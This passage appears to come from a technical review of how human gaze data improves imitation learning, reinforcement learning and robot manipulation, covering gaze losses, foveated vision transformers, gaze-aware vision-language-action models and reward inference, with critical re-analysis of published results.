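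Zhang and colleagues suggest that gaze reveals the player's target as well as removing distractions. In Seaquest, a submarine may have one enemy to its left and an identical one above it. The right move depends on which enemy the player is after, and the player's gaze shows which. During play, however, the agent has only the predictor's guess about where a player would look. The group reported that adding a gaze model increased game performance by 115% on the larger Atari-HEAD data set.

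Part of these gains comes from the second pathway making the network bigger. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Short and colleagues, 2020) trained the same two-pathway network but gave both pathways the ordinary image. With 300 minutes of demonstrations per game, this network scored 28% above plain behaviour cloning on average over 20 games, compared with 52% for AGIL. More than half of AGIL's advantage therefore came from the size of the network. In 8 of the 20 games, AGIL scored lower than plain behaviour cloning.

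A predicted map can also mislead the agent when there is nothing useful to look at. The eyes take in little during a saccade, and people sometimes rest their gaze on something without attending to it. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) therefore added a gate, a small network that controls whether the policy receives the gaze map at each frame. The gate opened in 7% of frames in Seaquest and no more than 37% in any of the six games. In Breakout, it tended to open when the ball was coming towards the paddle and close when it was moving away and the player had nothing to do.

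Thammineni and colleagues report that their system scored significantly higher than AGIL and than a version whose gate opened at random. But it predicted the players' actions better than AGIL did in only two of the six games. They argue that prediction accuracy matters less than the score, because several moves can be equally good and a prediction counts as wrong if the player chose a different one. The gate also needs a gaze predictor during play.

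Gaze can also control dropout, which randomly switches off a network's units during training. In gaze-dependent dropout, units that respond to places near the predicted gaze are more likely to stay on. Bera and colleagues cite a simulated driving study in which this method reduced the network's steering angle errors by about 24% on roads that weren't in its training data, compared with 17% for using gaze to modify the image. The method adds no parameters to the policy network, but it also needs predicted gaze at run time.

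### Gaze as a lesson

A gaze predictor takes computing time and can fail in unfamiliar scenes. The alternative is to use gaze only during training. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) treats gaze used this way as "privileged information", which is available during training but not afterwards. Most methods of this kind add a loss term that compares where the demonstrator looked with where the network responds most strongly.

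#### A penalty for overlooking things

Saran and colleagues based their coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) on the last convolutional layer, which still has the layout of the image. They combine its feature maps into one and normalise it, so that the activations $f'_{ij}$ add up to 1. The loss is the divergence from the gaze map $g$:

$$\mathrm{CGL}=\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\log\frac{g_{ij}}{f'_{ij}}$$

The full loss is $(1-\alpha)L_{BC}+\alpha\,\mathrm{CGL}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the gaze term, CGL. Suppose the player looks only at the ball. If half of the network's activation is on the ball, CGL is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If only 1% is on the ball, it is 4.6. The penalty is therefore small when the network responds to other things as well as the ball, but large when it nearly ignores the ball. Because the activations must add up to 1, any activation elsewhere reduces the share on the ball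 and raises the loss. Saran and colleagues' statement that activation elsewhere carries no penalty is therefore not quite right.

With 15 minutes of demonstrations, CGL scored higher than behaviour cloning in 19 of 20 games. The exception was Enduro, where it scored 64% lower. The average gain was 95%, but it falls to 42% without Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. With 300 minutes, CGL scored higher in all 20 games, and the average gain was 86%.

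Saran and colleagues also displayed the previous action on the screen. On average, this lowered behaviour cloning's score by 48% and CGL's by 34%, so gaze prevented only some of the confusion. The paper also reports a 571% advantage for CGL in this test, but most of that comes from the game Hero. Without Hero, the advantage is about 100%.

#### Predicting gaze along with the action

Bera and colleagues gave a network two outputs, one for the action and one for the point where the demonstrator was looking, and trained both at once:

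$$L=\lambda_1\lVert \hat g-g\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert \hat a-a\rVert^2$$

The gaze and action outputs share most of the network. To predict gaze, the shared part has to represent the objects that people look at, and the action output can then use that representation too. After training, the agent can ignore the gaze output.

A simulated drone learned from 180 human flights to fly through a forest to a yellow truck. The version trained with gaze reached the truck in 30.5% of test flights, compared with 16.8% for behaviour cloning, and did better in all six training runs. Both versions crashed in roughly half of their flights, so gaze helped the drone find the truck but not avoid trees.

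Bera and colleagues also conclude that the gaze version took shorter paths, because it scored 0.14 for path efficiency, compared with 0.08 without gaze. But the usual version of this score counts a failed flight as zero, and the success rate rose by about the same factor as the score. If they used the usual version, successful flights were about equally direct with and without gaze.

#### Matching the whole map

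GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, is also a loss, but it uses a richer gaze map. For frame $i$, the map includes looks from the $k$ frames before and after:

$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal N\!\left(p_{i+j},\;\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\right)$$

Here $p_{i+j}$ is the gaze position in a nearby frame, and $\mathcal N$ is a round patch centred on it. With $\alpha=0.7$, the value used for Atari, a gaze position three frames away counts about a third as much as the current one. The map includes past positions because players remember what they have just seen, and future positions because the eyes often reach an object before the player acts on it. Fixations dominate the map because they last for several frames, while saccades contribute almost nothing.

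The loss is the squared difference between this map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the network's activation map $A(o_i)$:

$$L=L_{BC}+\frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert A(o_i)-g_i\rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the number of pixels.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the network's actions can't depend on a misleading cue if the person's gaze stays the same when only the cue changes, and if the network's internal features contain nothing that couldn't be recovered from the gaze map. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. A driver may glance at a flashing indicator, and features that contained only the gaze map would show that the driver was looking at the traffic light, but not whether it was red. The loss can therefore make a misleading cue less prominent, but it can't guarantee that the cue has no effect on the network's actions.

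### How the methods compare

The most useful comparison comes from the same paper. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games, trained each method eight times per game, and tested each trained agent for 100 episodes. The table shows average gains over behaviour cloning in the normal games and in versions that display the previous action. "Blurred copies" trains the network to treat an image as unchanged when the irrelevant parts are blurred, and as different when the parts the person looked at are blurred. OREO, which doesn't use gaze, hides randomly chosen objects during training so that the network can't rely on any single one.

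| Method | Needs gaze at run time | Normal games | Previous action displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze map as an extra image channel (ViSaRL) | Yes | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| Masked second image (AGIL) | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Gaze-dependent dropout | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Coverage-based loss (CGL) | No | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Blurred copies | No | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Predicting gaze and action together | No | 5.2% | 12.8% |
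| GABRIL | No | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with gaze-dependent dropout | Yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| OREO | No gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |

These gains are much smaller than those in the original papers. CGL's gain fell from around 90% to about 1%. Differences in the recordings, game settings and networks may explain some of the gap, but the earlier evidence was also weaker than it looked. Saran and colleagues averaged scores over 30 episodes of a trained policy, which doesn't measure how much scores would vary if they retrained the network. Their behaviour cloning agents scored lower with 300 minutes of demonstrations than with 15 in 8 of the 20 games, so chance or differences between players must have had a large effect. They also tried seven values of $\alpha$ for CGL, which gave it more chances to do well than behaviour cloning had.

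The 179% figure in GABRIL's abstract compares its gain with the gains of other methods, and isn't the amount by which scores rose. In the normal games, GABRIL did slightly worse than behaviour cloning in Assault, Enduro and Road Runner, and its largest gain was 53%, in Demon Attack. OREO, which doesn't use gaze, did equally well on average in these games. Gaze was clearly more valuable when the games included a planted cue that the agent had to ignore, but GABRIL recovered only 37% of the points that behaviour cloning had lost to the cue in Demon Attack, and 44% in Q*bert.

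In simulated driving, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% in new weather and light. The training used 200 demonstrations, or 71 minutes of driving. The researchers trained only one model per method, so small differences between the methods mean little. In two Atari games, agents still performed reasonably well when only 20% of the demonstrations included gaze, so researchers could add a small gaze recording to a large existing data set.

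### Robots that follow instructions

In 2026, researchers applied the same idea to vision-language-action models. These are large networks, already trained on many robots or images, that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. They divide each picture into patches and compute how much attention the instruction gives to each patch. This makes a gaze loss easy to add, because the attention $S$ is already a distribution over the image:

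$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}(G\,\Vert\,S)$$

In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) used this loss without recording any demonstrator's gaze. They took $G$ from an existing model that predicts gaze in first-person video. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving a bowl to a plate, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. In the ten tasks that test spatial relations, success rose from 50% to 100% when the object was next to a plate, but fell from 100% to 91% when it was on a cookie box and from 80% to 73% when it was in a drawer. On a real robot, success rates on three tasks rose by 8 to 12 percentage points.

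For *GazeAct*, the same group recorded real gaze. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot while watching its camera picture on a screen with an eye tracker, and gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. An operator sees one camera view at a time, but the robot uses three, so software searches the other views for the point the operator looked at. If it can't find the point, it uses the centre of the picture. It found a match in 71% of cases for the right wrist camera and 79% for the left.

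Average success over 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Each method had 100 trials per task, half of them with moved objects or new distractors, and the gain was about 10 points in these harder trials as well. Gains ranged from 3 points for hammering a nail to 25 for putting a cup on a plate. With 100 trials, a difference of less than about 14 points in a single task could be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for improvement in all 18. The robot needs neither an eye tracker nor a gaze predictor when performing the tasks.

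Both papers found that the weight on gaze, $\lambda$, must be small. Pani and Yang's models reached 90.8% with $\lambda=0.001$, did no better than without gaze at $\lambda=0.01$, and fell to 41.6% at $\lambda=10$. GazeAct's results on six tasks followed the same pattern, with 73.5%, 58.0% and 38.0%. A person's gaze evidently helps a robot learn where to look, but a robot that has to reproduce it closely gets worse at the task. A practical drawback is that the useful range of $\lambda$ is narrow, so whoever trains the robot has to search for the right value.

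### Human gaze or any sensible mask

A gaze loss makes a network concentrate on part of the image, and that might help even if the part came from somewhere other than a person's eyes. GazeAct provides the most direct test of this. For six of the tasks, the researchers trained the robot with different targets for its attention:

| Target for the robot's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
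| All patches equally | 49.5% |
| The centre of the picture | 55.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| The operators' recorded gaze | 73.5% |

Directing the robot's attention to an arbitrary place hurt performance, so the benefit doesn't come simply from adding an extra loss. Predicted gaze gave a gain of 7.7 points without any new eye tracking, compared with 14 points for recorded gaze. The 6.3-point difference is probably real, since recorded gaze did better in all six tasks, but repeated training runs would make this more certain.

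GazeAct calls its gaze-prediction model a saliency estimator, but the model is the same kind that Pani and Yang used and was trained on human eye movements. The test therefore compares two forms of human gaze, one of which comes from people in other settings. GazeAct does not test a mask that software draws around the objects named in the instruction. For "put the cup on the plate", such a mask would cover much of what the operators looked at and take almost no effort to produce.

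Saran and colleagues replaced the gaze map in CGL with a simpler substitute, a map of whatever had moved in the last four frames. They tested both maps on an algorithm that learns from video of the game without knowing which keys the player pressed. With 300 minutes of video, the average gain in score was 344% with gaze and 213% with motion, and they conclude that gaze contains information beyond motion. But this difference comes from one game, Centipede, where gaze raised the score by 4,460% and motion by 1,894%. In the other 16 games for which both gains can be calculated, both averaged 108%.

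Those games may not be a fair test of gaze either, because many of the agents played very poorly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents with gaze and with motion both scored exactly 210 in all 30 episodes, while people average about 28,000. The identical scores suggest that the agents repeated one fixed series of moves.

A network can even find for itself which parts of an image to focus on. *ActGaze* (2026) describes a method that alters parts of the image, observes how much the robot's predicted action changes, and trains the robot to concentrate on the parts that affected the action. This improved performance on four high-precision tasks on a real robot without human gaze or labels. But if the robot already relies on the wrong cue, altering that cue will change its action, and the method will mark the cue as important. *ActGaze* acknowledges that such biases can persist through repeated rounds of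 training. Human gaze should help correct them because it comes from outside the network. This is the best argument for recording gaze, and OREO's weaker results with a planted cue also support it.

### Gaze in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by trial and error is less prone to causal confusion than one that only imitates. If it waits for the brake indicator to light up before braking, it crashes and receives a penalty. Gaze could still save time by showing the agent which of several thousand pixels to learn about.

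Trained agents seem to develop somewhat human-like attention anyway. Saran and colleagues compared maps of what influenced the decisions of reinforcement learning agents in six games with predicted human gaze. In every game, the predicted gaze matched the map of the agent trained on that game better than the maps of the agents trained on the other five, though only slightly better in Phoenix. The agents also responded to places where people didn't look. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) describes the gaze predictor's accuracy as critical to such comparisons, because nobody has watched the frames that the agent produces.

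The most extensive test used gaze to learn a reward. In T-REX, an existing method, software ranks recorded games from worst to best, here by their scores. A network $\hat r$ then learns to give each state a reward such that better games collect more in total. For a game $\tau_j$ that ranks above $\tau_i$, it maximises

$$\log\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}$$

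An agent then trains on the learned reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Like a policy, the reward network can learn misleading cues, for example by rewarding something that tends to appear late in long games. Saran and colleagues added CGL to the reward network's loss, so gaze affected the agent's reward but did not directly guide its attention.

With 30 minutes of play per game, scores rose in 15 of 20 games. In Breakout, the score rose from 46 to 387, and the reward network with gaze responded to the ball while the one without gaze didn't. The average gain was 390%, but it drops to about 177% without Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 to 37 and people score over 30,000. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score fell by 40%. Players of that game often watch two places at once, and the network learned to cover only one of them. Ten times as much data didn't make the method more reliable. The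 Ms. Pac-Man score improved, but scores fell by 51% in Phoenix and 17% in Centipede.

Other work helps the agent process images before it starts to learn the task. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) reports that ViSaRL improves robot control by first training the image-processing part of the network on maps of what people consider important. People mark these maps by hand, so they are explicit feedback, not gaze. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the eye movements of all four Atari-HEAD players with what trained agents attend to in the same games, in order to find features that agents could use. The agent in *Gaze on the Prize* itself uses no human data. It learns where to point a movable, gaze-like focus by contrasting experiences that led to high and low returns.

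## Letting gaze decide where a robot looks while it acts

A gaze loss affects which parts of a picture a network responds to, but the network still receives the whole picture in equal detail. Human eyes see sharply only at the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, so people keep moving their eyes to whatever they need next. *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that seeing everything that sharply would require a primary visual cortex about a thousand times larger.

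A foveated policy uses this same arrangement, receiving one spot of the picture in detail and the rest coarsely or not at all. While the arm closes on the red can, the policy gets a detailed view of the can and only a few blurred patches for the cereal box. Using the operator's gaze during demonstrations is an obvious way to choose the spot.

### From the operator's eyes to the robot's picture

Recording gaze takes little extra effort if the operator already wears a virtual-reality headset to control the robot. In Chuang and colleagues' system, two robot arms follow the operator's hand controllers, and a third arm carries a pair of cameras and follows the operator's head. The headset displays the camera video and tracks where each eye points. The operator sees each video frame slightly late, so the robot numbers the frames, and the headset sends back each gaze position with the number of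 the frame on display. Software interpolates gaze positions for frames that have none.

When the robot works alone, there is no operator to follow, so it needs a gaze predictor. Chuang and colleagues tried two designs. In one, a separate network gives every position $x$ in the picture a score $h(x)$, and the predicted gaze point is the average position, weighted by those scores:

$$\hat g=\sum_x x\,\frac{e^{h(x)}}{\sum_y e^{h(y)}}$$

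Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat g$ and the operator's gaze. The policy then receives the picture foveated at $\hat g$ and outputs the next 16 movements. In the other design, the policy predicts the operator's next gaze points together with the movements, as if the eye were one more joint. This design doesn't need a separate network to predict gaze, but the policy has to predict where to look in a picture it hasn't received yet.

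Squared distance works badly when two places are equally plausible. Suppose the operator looks at the can half the time and at the marked spot half the time in much the same situation. The prediction with the smallest average error lies halfway between them, perhaps on the green bottle. A mixture density model avoids this by predicting several points $\mu_k$, each with a probability $w_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$:

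$$p(g\mid o)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathcal N(g;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2 I)$$

The robot can then look at the most likely point instead of the average.

### Ignoring objects and threading needles

Heecheol Kim, Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi used a model of this kind in 2020, in one of the first robots to learn from an operator's gaze. As Chuang and colleagues describe it, the system cropped the picture around the predicted gaze point and passed the crop to the policy. An object outside the crop can't directly influence the movement, whereas a gaze loss only makes such influence less likely. *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck* (2025) credits the approach with making robots more robust to irrelevant objects. The weak point is the predictor, which still has to process those objects. If it predicts a gaze point on one of them, the policy gets a crop of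 the wrong object.

A small crop also leaves out the surroundings, which the robot needs to reach for something. *Gaze-based dual resolution deep imitation learning for high-precision dexterous robot manipulation* (Kim, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2021) used two resolutions for needle threading. A low-resolution image of the whole scene guides a fast movement that brings the thread close to the needle, then a high-resolution image of the area around the gaze point guides slow, precise movements. This let a general-purpose robot arm thread a needle without the policy having to process the whole scene in high resolution. A 2024 follow-up for two-armed robots used gaze to switch between large reaching movements and small local ones.

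These early predictors used only the current image. *Memory-based gaze prediction in deep imitation learning for robot manipulation* (2022) points out that people's eye movements also depend on memory. For example, someone who has looked into one of two identical boxes will look into the other next, even though the current view doesn't show which box they have checked.

Gaze can also help divide a demonstration into steps, because people usually look at the next object when they finish with the last one. *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills* combines gaze with "bottlenecks", poses that the robot's hand reaches before the reusable part of an action begins. If somebody moves a can that the robot has learned to pick up, the robot needs a new path to the bottleneck but can reuse the grasp.

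### What 20 patches save

Many robot policies process pictures with a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and compares every patch with every other. Chuang and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the same area:

- The fine grid has 18 × 18 patches, each 16 pixels wide, which makes 324.
- The coarse grid has 4 × 5 patches, each 64 pixels wide, which makes 20.
- The foveated pattern also has 20 patches, with small ones around the gaze point and larger ones in rings further out. Software shrinks the larger patches to 16 pixels, so the outer parts of the picture lose detail.

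Foveation cuts the number of patches from 324 to 20, a factor of 16.2, and the number of comparisons between patches from 104,976 (324²) to 400 (20²). For a batch of 64 pictures, the vision network's total computation fell from 1,905 billion operations to 116 billion, a factor of 16.5. The total falls roughly in proportion to the number of patches because a network of this size does most of its computation on each patch separately, and comparisons would make up most of it only with many more patches.

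The saving for the whole policy is smaller, because generating movements takes as much computation as before. With the separate gaze predictor, a training step took 124 milliseconds instead of 833, and producing a set of movements took 106 milliseconds instead of 335. These times are also for 64 pictures at once. A working robot processes one picture at a time, which leaves much of a graphics processor idle, so foveation may save less time in practice.

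The coarse grid needs only 127 billion operations, so it saves almost as much computation without any gaze data. Recording gaze is justified only if 20 patches arranged around the predicted gaze point work better than 20 in an even grid.

### Success rates with fewer patches

Chuang and colleagues compared the policies on six simulated two-armed tasks, including threading a needle, pouring from a test tube and hanging a package on a hook. They trained a separate policy for each task on 100 demonstrations from one operator, then tested it with and without small objects scattered as distractors. In half of the comparisons, the vision network first learned general features by filling in missing parts of 60,000 photographs. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks.

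| | Fine grid, 324 patches | Coarse grid, 20 patches | Foveated, separate gaze predictor | Foveated, gaze predicted with movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 46% | 52% | 68% | 51% |
| No pretraining, distractors | 30% | 37% | 49% | 48% |
| Pretraining | 70% | 66% | 74% | 63% |
| Pretraining, distractors | 45% | 36% | 51% | 50% |

With the separate gaze predictor, the foveated policy beat the coarse grid in every row, by 8 to 16 points, so the arrangement around the gaze point seems to matter. Its lead over the fine grid nearly disappeared with pretraining. The 4-point difference without distractors could easily be chance, as each policy had 50 attempts per task. The researchers also reported the best of ten checkpoints for each policy, which somewhat inflates all of these numbers.

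Foveation doesn't always make robots more robust to distractors. With pretraining, distractors lowered the success rate by 24 points for the fine grid and 23 for the foveated policy with a separate gaze predictor, though the foveated policy still succeeded more often. In the test-tube task, its success rate fell from 92% to 30%. Chuang and colleagues note that distractors can pull the predicted gaze away from its target, particularly in this task. The policy that predicted gaze and movements together lost only 13 points on average, but it did badly at hanging the package, where it had to shift its gaze from the package to a small hook at the blurred edge of the picture.

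On a real robot, the researchers tested only the fine grid and the foveated policy that uses a separate predictor. The robot dropped a ball through a toy hoop in 64% of attempts with the fine grid and 62% with foveation, and put a toothbrush into a small hole in 24% and 18%. With distractors, the success rates were 48% and 56% for the ball and 18% and 14% for the toothbrush. All these differences could be due to chance. Similar performance with 6% of the patches is still useful, but the test left out the coarse grid, so we can't tell whether the robot needed gaze to achieve it.

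A later comparison was less favourable. In *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that they credit to *Look, Focus, Act* on the same six simulated tasks, but trained it on all six together. It succeeded in 43% of attempts under normal conditions, 14% with distractors and none when the lighting changed. π0.5, a large robot model without gaze, fell from 41% to 22% with distractors and 23% with different lighting. Li and colleagues describe the foveated policy's architecture differently from Chuang and colleagues, so they may not have tested the same policy. But Chuang and colleagues also report that their vision networks were sensitive to lighting, which they attribute to limited pretraining.

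### Learning where to look without a person

A robot could also work out for itself where to look, as *ActGaze* does within a fixed picture. *Eye, Robot* (Kerr, Hari and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a camera that turns like an eyeball, next to a robot arm. While an operator demonstrates a task, a separate 360-degree camera records the surroundings. Software can later use this recording to produce the turning camera's view in any direction, so the robot can practise where to point it using recorded demonstrations.

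Two policies learn together. The hand policy uses behaviour cloning to predict the operator's movements from the eye's picture. The eye policy uses reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r_t=-d(\hat A_t, A_t)$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the path that the hand policy predicts for the gripper, $A_t$ is the path in the demonstration, and $d$ is the distance between them. The eye gets a higher reward for looking in directions that help the hand predict the right movement. It needs no recordings of human gaze.

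The eye learned to search for a towel outside its view and to turn towards a bucket once the hand had grasped the towel. The robot got the towel into the bucket in 72% of attempts. In a task with an eraser and a shelf, a camera on the gripper did better than the eye (100% against 60%). But when somebody moved the shelf after the grasp, the robot with the eye succeeded every time, and the one with the gripper camera only 10% of the time. Foveation also helped, as the average error in reaching for an emergency-stop button rose from 4.4 to 6.4 centimetres when the same number of patches was spread evenly.

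The trained robot also sometimes looked left, found no towel, and then grasped at an average position on the right without looking there. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to the small number of demonstrations near the edges of the workspace.

*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), a more precise successor to *Eye, Robot*, uses a fixed pair of cameras and software that turns the two views towards a chosen point. A gaze policy first learns to find and follow any of the task's objects. A second network then learns which object to look at and when, with a reward much like the earlier system's. The researchers trained the robot on 10 to 53 minutes of demonstrations per task and ran over 1,000 trials on real robots.

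Across seven tasks, including capping a marker and putting a straw into a cup, the robot succeeded in 67% of trials with gaze and 27% with the same cameras but no gaze. It succeeded in 52% with one fixed view and a camera on each wrist. Gaze outperformed the wrist cameras mainly in tasks where the grasped object blocked their view. Without foveation, the success rate fell from 67% to 47%.

In simulation, removing foveation made no difference, and the benefit came from expressing the robot's movements relative to the point it was looking at. "Move 5 centimetres towards the point of gaze" is correct wherever the can stands, while a movement in table coordinates has to change with the can's position. When Hari and colleagues switched to fixed coordinates, the gaze policy did no better than one without gaze. So gaze provides a convenient origin for the robot's movements, in addition to a sharper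 picture.

Clutter remained a serious problem. With colourful objects scattered on the table, the robot finished the task in only 17 of 75 trials (23%), compared with about 83% on the same three tasks without clutter. It made the right first grasp in 56 of the 75 cluttered trials. The version with wrist cameras made the right first grasp in 35 and finished the task in 8.

Neither study compared its self-taught gaze with an operator's gaze on the same task, so it is unclear which works better. The self-taught gaze often resembled human looking, for example by settling on an object before the grasp, but it also went to places a person might not look. While handling the marker, the robot sometimes looked at a pencil pouch that was always in roughly the same place, apparently as a reference point. This is a reason not to copy human gaze too closely, because the best place for a robot to look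 depends on its own cameras and policy.

Learning where to look adds to the work of training a robot. Kerr and colleagues found that their method trained much more slowly than ordinary behaviour cloning. Hari and colleagues used eight graphics processors for each training run and had to list the relevant objects for every task. Recording gaze takes almost no extra effort when the operator already wears a headset with an eye tracker.

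### Adding gaze to vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models need far more data than a single operator can supply. First-person video from smart glasses and headsets is one source. For *GazeVLA*, Li and colleagues combined 13 existing collections into more than 150 million frames with labels for hand positions and gaze. They then added 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task, without gaze data, and 100 to 200 human demonstrations recorded with eye-tracking glasses.

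The model first predicts a gaze point and then uses it to choose the movements:

$$\pi(a,i\mid s,o,l)=\pi(i\mid o,l)\;\pi(a\mid i,s,o,l)$$

Here $i$ is the gaze point, $a$ the movements, $s$ the position of the robot or hand, $o$ the picture and $l$ the instruction. The picture isn't foveated, so gaze adds information without saving any computation. Predicting gaze added 12 milliseconds to the 32 each decision already took.

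On six real tasks, GazeVLA's success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of π0.5. But π0.5 learned the tasks only from robot demonstrations, while GazeVLA also had human ones, which probably account for some of the gain. A fairer comparison used the same data with and without the gaze step. The model succeeded in 39 of 50 pick-and-place trials with gaze and 32 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the pretraining on human video, it succeeded in only 16, so the videos evidently mattered more than the gaze labels.

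Li and colleagues also replaced the predicted gaze point while the robot was collecting fruit:

| Source of the point | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model's own gaze prediction | 65% |
| Live gaze from a person wearing glasses | 65% |
| A vision-language model choosing a relevant point | 50% |
| No point | 40% |
| Random points | 25% |

The robot used the point, since random ones made it perform worse. Once the model had learned to predict gaze, live human gaze gave no further improvement. Li and colleagues think gaze did better than the vision-language model's points because people look ahead to the next object. This is plausible, but the rates suggest about 20 trials per source, which would make the difference only three trials.

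Whether this gaze is implicit feedback is also debatable. Li and colleagues asked demonstrators to move like a robot and focus on relevant objects, so they were partly looking in order to teach. People may also look at different things when they use their own hands than when they steer a robot. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) studies this for pick-and-place tasks with several demonstration devices.

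Predicted gaze can replace recordings if it is accurate enough. Pani and Yang, who trained their models on predicted gaze, checked it against the eye movements of people watching videos of the simulated robot. They compared the 64 picture patches where people looked most with the 64 that the predictor ranked highest, out of a grid of 256. Of all the patches in either set, 82% were in both, compared with about 14% expected from random choices. The agreement is good, but people watching a robot may not look where its operator would.

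### Pointing with the eyes

Some systems need a person's gaze while the robot is working. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines gaze with a vision-language model that infers what the user wants and chooses among the robot's existing skills, without task-specific training. *Gaze2Act* adds live gaze to a vision-language-action model. The user wears smart glasses, looks at an object and says a keyword. Software cuts the object out of the glasses' camera image, finds the most similar object in the robot's camera image and outlines it. If the task involves a specific part, such as a hammer's handle, the software also marks the point where the user looked. The model then receives an instruction like "pick up the outlined object".

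Over 15 tasks with 50 trials each, this system succeeded in 83.5% of trials. Two versions that found the object from a detailed written description succeeded in 41.5% and 39.6%, and the plain model in 23.2%. The advantage of gaze was larger when the object was harder to find from words. With several similar cups, the better of the two description-based versions succeeded in 94% of trials and the gaze version in 92%. With a transparent bottle, the description-based version fell to 28%, while the gaze version reached 84%. When the user changed their mind after the robot had started moving, the gaze version succeeded in only 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 and 4 for the others.

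*Gaze2Act* gives the need to tell visually identical objects apart as one reason for using gaze, but its software matches objects by appearance, so it could still mistake one of two identical cups for the other. The training data contained no recorded gaze, because the researchers marked the objects and points afterwards. The user looks at the object on purpose and says a keyword to confirm the choice, so the signal is an explicit instruction. A user with a free hand could supply the same information by tapping a screen, but the study doesn't compare the two methods.

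## Inferring goals and preferences from gaze and brain signals

Gaze and brain signals can be evidence of what a person wants in general. Looking at a cup and saying a keyword selects one object for one grasp, and a decoded "error" concerns one movement in one situation. But software can also fit a reward function to such signals, which the robot can then apply in situations that nobody has watched. For example, if a person's reactions suggest that they want 15 centimetres between the gripper and a green bottle, the robot can keep the same distance from a cereal box, or from the bottle after somebody has moved it.

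This requires an assumption about how people's wishes produce their reactions, and a wrong assumption can make the robot behave badly everywhere, not just in one position. Behaviour is also ambiguous. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains what a demonstrator did, but several usually fit equally well. Gaze or brain signals might help choose between them.

### Which landmark the teacher had in mind

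Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, built a task in which movement alone can't reveal the goal. They set a yellow bowl and a red plate on a table with a small gap between them, then asked people to put a ladle either to the right of the bowl or to the left of the plate. Both instructions led to the same spot. They lead to different spots only after somebody moves the plate to the other end of the table.

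Twenty people took part, half of whom had worked with a robot arm before. They wore eye-tracking glasses and demonstrated the task both with their own hand in front of the robot's camera and by pushing the robot's arm through the movement. Because of tracking problems, only 16 people's data was usable. On average, they looked longer at the object named in the instruction. The difference was statistically significant when people used their own hand, but when they moved the robot's arm it was significant only for the novices.

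To use this, Saran and colleagues gave the reward function a simple form. Each object $i$ has five points $c_{ij}$, one at its centre and four around it, and the reward for putting the ladle at $x$ is

$$R(x)=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e^{-\lVert x-c_{ij}\rVert^2/\sigma_i^2}$$

A large weight $w_{ij}$ makes it desirable to put the ladle near that point. The algorithm then looks for probable reward functions, given the demonstrations $D$ and the gaze data $G$:

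$$P(R\mid D,G)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R\mid G)$$

The first factor is high if the demonstrated placement would earn a high reward. The second penalises reward functions that conflict with the gaze data. If someone looked at the bowl for six seconds and the plate for two, a reward function that gives more total weight to the plate gets a penalty of 6/2, or 3. The published formula for this factor is never positive, so it must be a log probability rather than a probability.

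The researchers then tested the learned reward functions on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. The table shows the policy loss, the reward the robot missed by not choosing the best position.

| Five demonstrations | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Own hand, right of the bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 |
| Own hand, left of the plate | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Moving the arm, right of the bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 |
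| Moving the arm, left of the plate | 0.081 | 0.032 |

Without gaze, the algorithm seems to have chosen the plate, which was nearly right for one instruction and badly wrong for the other. When it had only one demonstration, given by moving the arm, it favoured the bowl, so its choice was more or less arbitrary. Gaze helped most where this guess was wrong. It helped less when people moved the arm, probably because they kept glancing at the gripper. In a second task, pouring pasta from cups into bowls, people switched between objects 12 times as often when they moved the arm.

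Gaze can also indicate which step of a task a person is doing. When people poured with their own hand, they looked at the object that mattered for the current step at least 70% of the time. Saran and colleagues report that gaze improved automatic recognition of the steps by up to 6%, but that figure comes from the weaker of two networks. The best accuracy was 87.0% without gaze and 88.9% with it.

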